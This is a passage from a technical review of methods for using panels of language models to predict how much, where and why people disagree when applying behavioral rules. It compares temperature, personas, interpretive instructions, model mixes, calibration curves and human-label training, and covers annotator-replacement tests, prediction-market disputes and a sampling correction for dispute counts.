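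Reasoning had mixed effects. Ordinary models generally predicted how people's answers split better when the prompt asked them to reason step by step. Ni and colleagues also tested the DeepSeek-R1 family, which learned to reason at length by solving problems with checkable answers. On the items that divided people most, these models beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18 percent of comparisons.

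The researchers then read 40 items on which the largest R1 model and its ordinary counterpart made different predictions. In 85 percent of them, the reasoning model's output focused on the guideline and reflected an assumption that everyone would apply it the same way, while the ordinary model's output took account of annotators' different backgrounds. A reasoning model's outputs could reflect the same assumption about a behavioral rule and so overlook the different ways people might interpret it. But R1 dates from early 2025, and newer reasoning models may behave differently.

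The test on the most divided items has the same weakness that made Stable Vicuna look better than it was. It includes only items on which the minority made up between a third and a half of annotators, so answering "50 percent" every time would never be off by more than 17 points. The language models' average errors ranged from 19 to 29 points. ModernBERT, a small model that Ni and colleagues trained on human labels, had the smallest error on the divided chatbot comparisons, at 9 points. Yet on ordinary chatbot comparisons, its predicted variance was almost uncorrelated with people's (0.003). It probably predicted a near-even split for most comparisons, which scores well on a test that contains only disputed ones.

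### Personas

Persona prompts are meant to add the variation that comes from who the reader is. Dong and colleagues found that personas stating only an identity produced too narrow a range of verdicts, especially in models without a reasoning step, so they added a paragraph about each person's values. They don't report how much this widened the range, and they compared their results with people's only on the order of policies, so it is unclear whether the added paragraph brings the amount of disagreement closer to that among people.

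Hu and Collier found that traits such as age, gender and education explained less than 10 percent of the variance in human labels on most subjective tasks, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). If these traits explain a tenth of the variance and each persona gives only its group's average rating, the personas' ratings will have about a third of the standard deviation of people's ratings.

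Personas can also exaggerate the differences between groups. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) cites evidence that simulations caricature social groups instead of reproducing the variety within them, and that demographic prompts can make simulations match some groups less closely. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), five models wrote self-descriptions for simulated people. The descriptions were generally most stereotyped and least varied for nonbinary personas, and the reverse for male personas.

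A model panel can match the overall level of human disagreement even if it caricatures the groups it simulates. Suppose 60 percent of university administrators and 40 percent of student activists think a policy prohibits a certain protest. An equal mix of the two groups would split 50–50. A panel with equal numbers of simulated administrators and activists would also split 50–50 if every administrator said yes and every activist said no, but the gap between the groups would be 100 percentage points instead of 20.

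In experiments by Dierking and colleagues, models became harder to steer toward the opposing view as one-sided training continued, even with explicit instructions. In most failures the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view, and refusals were rare. Training the models only to match answers to views restored much of the lost ability while mostly preserving their default answers. A persona prompt may therefore fail because post-training has weakened the model's ability to identify that persona's reading, and a more detailed prompt may not fully fix this.

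### Instructions on how to read

The twelve interpretive instructions that He and colleagues wrote vary how the model reads the rule rather than the persona it adopts. This is the most direct way to put rival readings into a panel. But giving each instruction one vote assumes that equal numbers of people read the rule in each way, and the study has no human verdicts to support that assumption.

He and colleagues also checked how many of the twelve instructions they needed. Using one model and 1,000 conversations, they began with the two instructions that disagreed most under a given rule, then repeatedly added whichever instruction raised the entropy most. After three or four instructions, adding more hardly raised the entropy. They conclude that either the range of readings is narrower than they had assumed or their list has gaps.

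Part of the leveling off comes from the entropy formula. When two instructions give different answers on a case, entropy is already at its maximum of 1 bit. A third instruction must match one of those answers, which lowers entropy to 0.92, so it can raise entropy only on cases where the first two gave the same answer. Later instructions can raise it on some cases and lower it on others. A new instruction could represent a reading that many people hold and still leave the average unchanged, so the result doesn't show that four instructions cover the readings people have.

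The choice of method can change which rules look ambiguous. With one model following the twelve instructions, the rule about equality and fair treatment was the most stable of all 56, with an entropy of at most 0.03 bits. When five models judged without instructions, at least one dissented on that rule in more than 85 percent of conversations. Even a 4–1 split has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the average entropy for the five models must have been above 0.6 bits. A developer would therefore have either left this rule alone or rewritten it first, depending on which panel they used.

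### Mixing models

Different models may read the same rule differently by default, which may be why the second panel split over equality. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that any two of its model annotators gave conflicting labels on 10 to 20 percent of safety items, even when both belonged to the same family. It also cites earlier findings that models disagree less than people on such tasks. Using models from different developers adds less variety than one would expect from the number of models, because their errors are correlated.

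Mixing strong and weak models increases disagreement more easily, but some of the increase is error. Suppose a panel of thirteen models classifies clear texts, and eleven are always right while two weak ones are each wrong one time in five. The average Gini impurity is then 0.056, all of it from error, because each text has only one reading. Nakamura and colleagues' panel scored about 0.08 on texts that the human coders found clear, so two such weak models could have produced most of that figure.

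Nakamura and colleagues advise having several people label a small sample, then excluding any model that agrees with them much less than they agree with each other. Li and colleagues, however, found that adding a few less accurate models moved a panel's label shares closer to people's. The advice and the finding are compatible, because random mistakes can make up for missing human disagreement in the totals. A panel that keeps its weak models may therefore come closer to matching how much people disagree, while giving a developer less reason to think that a particular split reflects two readings of the rule.

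Excluding models that fail the test can also remove a capable model with an unusual but consistent reading, just as it can remove a careful annotator with a minority view. Looking at the model's dissents across cases would help distinguish a different reading from mistakes. A model with a different reading should dissent on cases that have something in common, such as answers that are silent about equality, while mistakes should form less of a pattern.

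### Learning from people's verdicts

The remaining methods use human verdicts to correct or train the models. The least invasive method adjusts a model's output without changing the model. Inoshita and colleagues fitted a curve for each emotion that converts the model's rate into the expected human rate. This reduced the divergence from people by about 12 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14 percent for Llama, but slightly increased it for Qwen. Each fit used 1,600 comments with several human labels per comment.

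Unlike temperature, such a curve can correct for a model that is too strict. If people split evenly on the cases the model condemns 90 percent of the time, the curve can turn 90 into 50. Three of the four models leaned this way, finding disapproval in far more comments than people did. But the curve can't separate a disputed case from a clear one if the model gives both the same score.

Models trained on human label shares usually predict human disagreement better than language models do. The trained RoBERTa model had a divergence of 0.30, compared with about 0.45 for the best corrected language model, although some of the test comments may have been in RoBERTa's training data, which would improve its score. Ni and colleagues trained two small models on thousands of items to predict the share of people who chose a label. On four of the five datasets, the better of the two beat the best language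 model at both locating disagreement and predicting the shares. For hate speech, the correlation with human variance was 0.55, against 0.46 for the best language model. On chatbot helpfulness, the task closest to applying a behavioral rule, the trained models' correlations were close to zero, while the best language model reached 0.23.

Dierking and colleagues propose changing the language model itself. A developer specifies how often each view should appear in the model's answers, and training maximizes reward while keeping the answers close to those proportions. In their experiments, this moved the model's default answers closer to the chosen mix on one value dimension while improving its reward on another. The developer would need a poll to set proportions that resemble the public's. A single target for a whole set of cases would have the same weakness as temperature, because the model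 could match the overall mix while getting each case wrong.

None of these corrections shows which verdicts belong together in one person's reading. The 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition, which Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, came closer to doing so. Teams had to predict the share of annotators who chose each label and, in a separate task, which label each annotator chose. The winning system gave a language model as many of one person's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt, then asked it to predict how that person would label a new item. All three leading systems predicted individuals' labels first, then added up those predictions to get the shares.

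For the systems built on language models, a person's earlier labels were decisive, while demographic details made almost no difference. This fits Hu and Collier's finding that demographic traits explain little of the variation. It also suggests that personas built from a real person's earlier labels would work better than demographic ones.

This helped more on some datasets than on others. When predicting whether each of 506 people in nine languages would label online replies as ironic, the winning system was wrong on 29 percent of individual verdicts, compared with 32 percent for always choosing the most common label. On inference items all labeled by the same four people, the best system's error rate was 12 percent, compared with 35 percent for the most common label. The leading systems on that second dataset also used the annotators' written explanations, which a developer would have to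 collect.

Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether the systems can predict the verdicts of people who weren't in that data. If a rule is reworded, the verdicts in the prompt would still concern the old wording, and a system shown how someone read "demeaning" may not predict how they will read "insulting".

### What each method can match

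When no human verdicts are available, the best-supported ways to find disputed cases are asking models for percentages and using a mix of capable models. Estimating how much people disagree requires polling at least some of them, because a panel's own verdicts can't show how far it understates disagreement. The most promising way to capture the content of the disagreement is to predict particular people's verdicts from others they have given, although none of these studies tried this on behavioral rules.

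| Method | Location | Size | Content | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Little or no gain | Can match the average | Adds no reading | A few polled cases to choose the setting |
| Stated percentages | Better than sampling, still modest | Better than sampling | Gives shares, not individuals' readings | None to run |
| Personas | Moderate for whole policies | Uncertain | Risk of caricature | None to run |
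| Interpretive instructions | Untested | Untested | Adds plausible readings in unknown proportions | People's verdicts across cases, to weight the readings |
| Mixed models | Good on political texts | Too low on less reliable tasks | Misses readings that no model holds | A small sample with several labels per item, to screen models |
| Correction curves | Some gain | Moderate gain for most models | Corrects a shared lean | About 1,600 items with several labels each |
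| Training on label shares | Best on four of five datasets | Usually best | Gives shares, not individuals' readings | Thousands of items with several labels each |
| Individuals' earlier verdicts | Not measured separately | Best overall in the competition | Most promising | Several verdicts from each identified person |

The last method may also be one of the cheaper ones to try. Dong and colleagues paid participants about 15 cents per judgment. At that rate, ten verdicts from each of 50 people would cost $75, while five verdicts on each of 3,000 training cases would cost $2,250. One competition team used ten examples per annotator, so the $75 poll is a realistic start, though a developer would need more verdicts from the same people to check the predictions.

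## How to test a panel against people, and what an imperfect one is good for

A developer who has built a model panel still has to poll people to find out how well the panel matches them on the kind of rules it will judge. This poll is far smaller than the one the panel would replace.

### Choosing cases without the panel's help

The researcher should finalize the rules and cases before seeing any of the panel's verdicts. If the test contains only cases that divide the models, it will miss cases where the models agree and people don't, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

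Cases written by a model can leave out the same disputes. Dong and colleagues generated cases by giving GPT-5 two policies at a time and asking for situations that comply with one and violate the other. This finds hard cases efficiently, but it can't produce a dispute over a distinction that never appears in GPT-5's output. Their human poll avoided this problem by using real campus controversies.

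A random sample of chatbot conversations avoids it too, but most conversations raise no question under most rules. The researcher can add cases from a source that doesn't depend on the panel, such as user complaints, and give them less weight so that the results still describe ordinary use. The researcher also needs a separate set of cases for choosing the panel's prompt.

### How many people should judge each case

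Suppose 60 percent of the relevant population would say that a response breaks a rule. The table shows what polls of three sizes would find.

| People polled | Share who say "breaks" in about 95 of 100 polls | Polls with the correct majority | Corrected Gini impurity (true value 0.48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 to 100% | 65% | 0 or 0.67 |
| 30 | 43 to 77% | 82% | mostly 0.37 to 0.52 |
| 100 | 50 to 70% | 97% | mostly 0.42 to 0.51 |

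If people split 60–40 over a case, three of them would agree unanimously 28 percent of the time, and the case would look clear. Thirty people are enough to show that the case is disputed, but nearly one poll in five would end in a tie or the wrong majority. Gini impurity is easier to estimate here than the share of people on each side, because it differs by only 0.02 between a 50–50 split and a 60–40 split.

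Dong and colleagues paid 15 cents per judgment. At that rate, 100 cases would cost $450 with 30 people per case and $1,500 with 100. A researcher who wants only a rule's average disagreement can use three people per case and many more cases, because the corrected Gini impurity is right on average. To test content, the same people need to judge many of the cases.

### How well people predict each other

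Polls are noisy, so even a perfect panel would not match one exactly. To estimate how close a panel could come, the researcher randomly splits the people who judged each case into two halves, computes each half's disagreement on every case, and correlates the two sets of scores. If the halves correlate at r, a panel that matched the true disagreement exactly would correlate at √r with either half, because only the half's scores would contain sampling noise.

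The number of people in the human group strongly affects how well a panel's scores can correlate with theirs. Suppose half of the test cases split the population 60–40 and the other half split it 95–5. Scores from two separate groups of three people would correlate at only 0.34, and a perfect panel would reach 0.58 against one such group. With groups of 30, the figures are 0.91 and 0.96. A panel that correlates with human scores at 0.5 is therefore close to the best possible result with groups of three, but far from it with groups of 30.

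The test should also score people against the same reference as the panel, as in the matched comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues. One held-out person is enough for testing verdicts, but testing spread requires several. If 35 people judge each case, the researcher can set five aside at random, compare those five and a panel of five models separately with the other 30, and repeat with different groups of five.

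The results should come as separate figures, because one overall score can hide which kind of match failed:

- For location, the researcher reports the rank correlation between the panel's disagreement scores and people's.
- For size, the figure is the average difference between the two sets of corrected scores.
- Content requires the gap between the shares that say "breaks" on each case, and also how often a reader who condemns one case condemns another.

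### What replacement tests measure

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether the model's label or that person's agrees with more of the remaining people. Ties count in favor of both.

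The model beats that person if it does at least as well on a large enough share of items. Models get an allowance because they are cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the people are crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The researcher repeats the comparison for each person and corrects for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt.

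Passing the test is weak evidence that a panel reproduces human disagreement. Calderon and colleagues prove that when labels are categories, a judge that always gives the majority's label gets a perfect score, though a panel of such judges would never disagree. They acknowledge that subjective tasks, where disagreement is "a feature rather than a flaw", need other methods.

The test is also unreliable when most items get the same label. Experts rating whether summaries were consistent with the original news articles gave the top score 89 percent of the time, and Calderon and colleagues point out that a model that always gave the top score would pass. Similarly, a grader that called every response compliant could pass on a rule that few responses break. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels.

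*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed the requirement that the same people label every item. The test replaces one randomly chosen human label per item with the model's label, then checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small margin. With each model's best prompt, 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed.

With the standard prompt, 71 combinations passed, and in 49 of them the model's labels raised agreement above the human level. Higher agreement is useful if the goal is one reliable label per item, but in a study of disagreement, most of the passing combinations would make people look more united than they are. Omar and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version of the test, in which a model also fails if it raises agreement too much.

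They also suggest testing demographic groups separately. On a dataset of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators. Only one of them, Gemma-3-12B, passed in all 13 groups, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. Each group supplies fewer labels than the whole pool, which can make the test harder to pass, so these failures are a warning sign but don't prove that the models misread that group.

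Neither test suits a rule on which people barely agree beyond chance. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1 on Krippendorff's alpha, and they recommend at least 0.2. Their test also uses a single label from the model for each item. They leave comparing a model's full range of labels with people's to future work.

### When more than one verdict is right

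A person who thinks both verdicts are reasonable still has to pick one on most survey forms. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examine how this affects tests of model judges. They distinguish the answer a person picks from all the answers that person considers reasonable.

Two populations can both split 60–40 in favor of the verdict that naming a painkiller breaks the rule against medical advice, yet differ in which rulings they would accept. Suppose everybody in the first population accepts only the verdict they gave. A ruling that the response breaks the rule would then be unacceptable to 40 percent of them. In the second, 20 percent accept only "breaks", while the other 80 percent accept either verdict and split evenly when they have to choose one, so the same ruling would be acceptable to everybody.

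Guerdan and colleagues prove that single-choice answers can't distinguish such populations unless the form has an option for every combination of verdicts, such as "either verdict is reasonable". Adding that option also saves money, since in their simulations one rating per item on a complete form was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings on a form that forced a choice.

The same problem can create a false mismatch between people and models. If people who find both verdicts defensible usually tick "complies", while models that find both defensible usually tick "breaks", the panel will seem to read the rule differently from people even though it doesn't. Testers should therefore ask both people and models to mark every verdict they find defensible.

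Guerdan and colleagues showed how much this can matter by comparing five models as judges of toxic online comments. The human data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one category, and nobody had asked the people who chose it whether they would also accept "toxic", so the researchers tried several assumptions about how many would. If up to 20 percent would, Claude Sonnet 3.5 best matched people's decisions about which comments to filter. At 30 percent, Mistral Small was best, matching 84 percent of the decisions compared with Claude's 55 percent.

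Claude would have been chosen in both situations under the usual check, agreement with the majority label. In the second, that choice is 34 percent worse than the best available. This figure depends on an assumed percentage, so it shows how large the error could be, not its usual size.

### Predicting real disputes

A poll asks people about disputes they may never have had. Some rules also leave a record of real disputes, and prediction markets publish theirs. Hall and Paschal's *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* (2026) uses 10,000 contracts from two such markets, Kalshi and Polymarket. GPT-4.1 scored each contract from 0 to 3 on ten flaws, such as not naming the source that will settle the question. The researchers then trained a statistical model on the scores and the record of disputes.

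The success rate of roughly 75 percent at picking out the disputed contract from a pair (an AUC of 0.75) was measured on contracts left out of the training. Contracts with the worst grade ended in dispute 3.4 times as often as those with the best. The most informative flaws were a vague central question, uncertainty about which person or thing counts, and an unnamed source.

An AUC of 0.75 is useful for deciding what to read first, but it would miss many disputes. Suppose 200 of 10,000 contracts end in dispute, and the scores of disputed and undisputed contracts follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that flags a tenth of the undisputed contracts would flag 1,054 contracts and catch about 74 of the 200 disputes. A reviewer would find a dispute in 7 percent of the flagged contracts, compared with 2 percent of contracts chosen at random.

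The result may also be too favorable. Hall and Paschal worry that GPT-4.1 may have had information about some of the disputes when it scored the contracts, and they plan to repeat the test on contracts that have not yet been settled. Events whose outcomes are hard to judge may be harder to write contracts for, so better wording might prevent fewer disputes than the scores suggest. The statistical model was also fitted to past disputes, which a developer with a new rule doesn't have.

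Real disputes are also an imperfect standard, because an unclear contract causes no dispute if the situation it leaves unclear never arises. Hall and Paschal retell the case of a Liverpool merchant who in 1863 sold cotton that would arrive on the ship *Peerless* from Bombay. Two ships of that name were sailing from Bombay that season, and the buyer and seller had different ones in mind. A panel that read the contract without knowing about the second ship would probably have found it clear.

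For an AI company, the nearest equivalent might be complaints about refusals or cases that staff had to escalate. Some of these would come from users who understood a rule but disliked it, so someone would first have to separate objections to the rule from disagreements over what it means.

### Correcting the panel's count

A panel that misses some disputes can still help produce an honest estimate. Nakamura and colleagues developed a method for political texts that also works for a developer who wants to know what share of responses break a rule. Disputed cases have no single correct verdict, so the method counts all of them as compliant to get a lower bound and all of them as violations to get an upper bound:

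lower bound = (1/N) Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ

upper bound = lower bound + (1/N) Σ Aᵢ

N is the number of cases. Yᵢ is 1 if the grader finds a violation in case i, and Aᵢ is 1 if the case is disputed. In its basic form, the method assumes that the grader is right about the undisputed cases.

Having people check every case for a dispute would defeat the purpose of using a panel. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use disagreement among models to flag cases and correct the flags with a random sample that people review:

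corrected Aᵢ = flagᵢ + (Sᵢ/π)(Aᵢ − flagᵢ)

Sᵢ is 1 if case i is in the sample, and π is the probability that a case is sampled. Each mistake in the sample counts 1/π times because it also represents similar mistakes in cases nobody reviewed.

Suppose a panel flags 120 of 1,000 cases. People review a random 100 and find six disputes that the panel missed and two flagged cases that are not disputed. Since π is 0.1, the corrected count is 120 + (6 − 2)/0.1 = 160. The sample also gives estimates for the groups behind that total:

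| | Disputed | Not disputed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 820 | 880 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

A developer who reviewed only the flagged cases would find the 20 false alarms and lower the count from 120 to 100. The six missed disputes in the sample represent roughly 60 among the 880 unflagged cases, which the developer would not review. The new estimate would therefore be less accurate than the original, even though it would seem more careful.

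In the same example, suppose the grader finds violations in 200 of the 1,000 cases, including 50 of the flagged ones. Without the correction, the bounds would be 15 and 27 percent. If the grader found violations in three of the six missed disputes and one of the two false alarms, the corrected number of disputed cases marked as violations would be 50 + (3 − 1)/0.1 = 70, and the bounds would become 13 and 29 percent.

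With a sample of 100 reviewed cases, the 95 percent margin of error on the corrected count is about 52, so the true number of disputes could plausibly be anywhere from 108 to 212. That range includes the panel's original 120. With 400 reviewed cases and the same error rates, the margin would shrink to about 21.

The correction also depends on reviewers recognizing disputes. Nakamura and colleagues advise them to mark a text as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out a second defensible classification, because missed disputes can make the bounds too narrow, while false ones only make them wider. But people overestimate how many others share their reading, as Waldon and colleagues found with insurance contracts, so a lone reviewer will probably miss some disputes. Polling 30 people on each of the 100 sampled cases would be safer, with a threshold set in advance for how much dissent makes a case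 disputed.

### What an imperfect panel is good for

The panel in this example misses more than a third of the disputes, but it would still help choose which cases people should review. The 120 flagged cases contain about 100 disputes, while 120 cases chosen at random would contain about 19. For this use, the panel's verdicts only have to divide more often on cases that people dispute than on other cases. They don't have to lean the same way as people's verdicts or be divided to the same degree.

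The same is true when a drafting team wants difficult examples to discuss, or when a company decides which responses to send to a second human grader. If the team also reviews a random sample of the unflagged cases, it can estimate what the search misses and still search efficiently.

A panel has to meet a stricter standard when it is used to compare two drafts of a rule. Its disagreement scores can be too low for both drafts, but they have to be too low by a similar amount, or the wrong draft may look clearer. It is doubtful that the errors are similar when a developer has picked the lowest-scoring of many drafts, so people should judge new cases under the old and new wording before the developer adopts the new one.

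Before calling a rule clear, a developer needs to know that people disagree about only a small share of cases, and a panel that flags few cases can't establish that. In the example, people would dispute about 7 percent of the cases that the panel did not flag. The developer can estimate the share directly by having enough people judge a random sample of cases. If none of 100 sampled cases is disputed, the true share is probably below 3 percent.

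A panel must match people in content if it is used to tell the public that 40 percent of people read a rule strictly, to predict how many users will object to a ruling, or to choose the verdict that most people would accept. A panel can rank cases well and still put the majority on the wrong side, so these uses need either human verdicts on the cases in question or a panel that has already predicted the verdicts of similar people on similar rules. A developer who changes the models, the prompts or the type of rule has to test the panel against people again.
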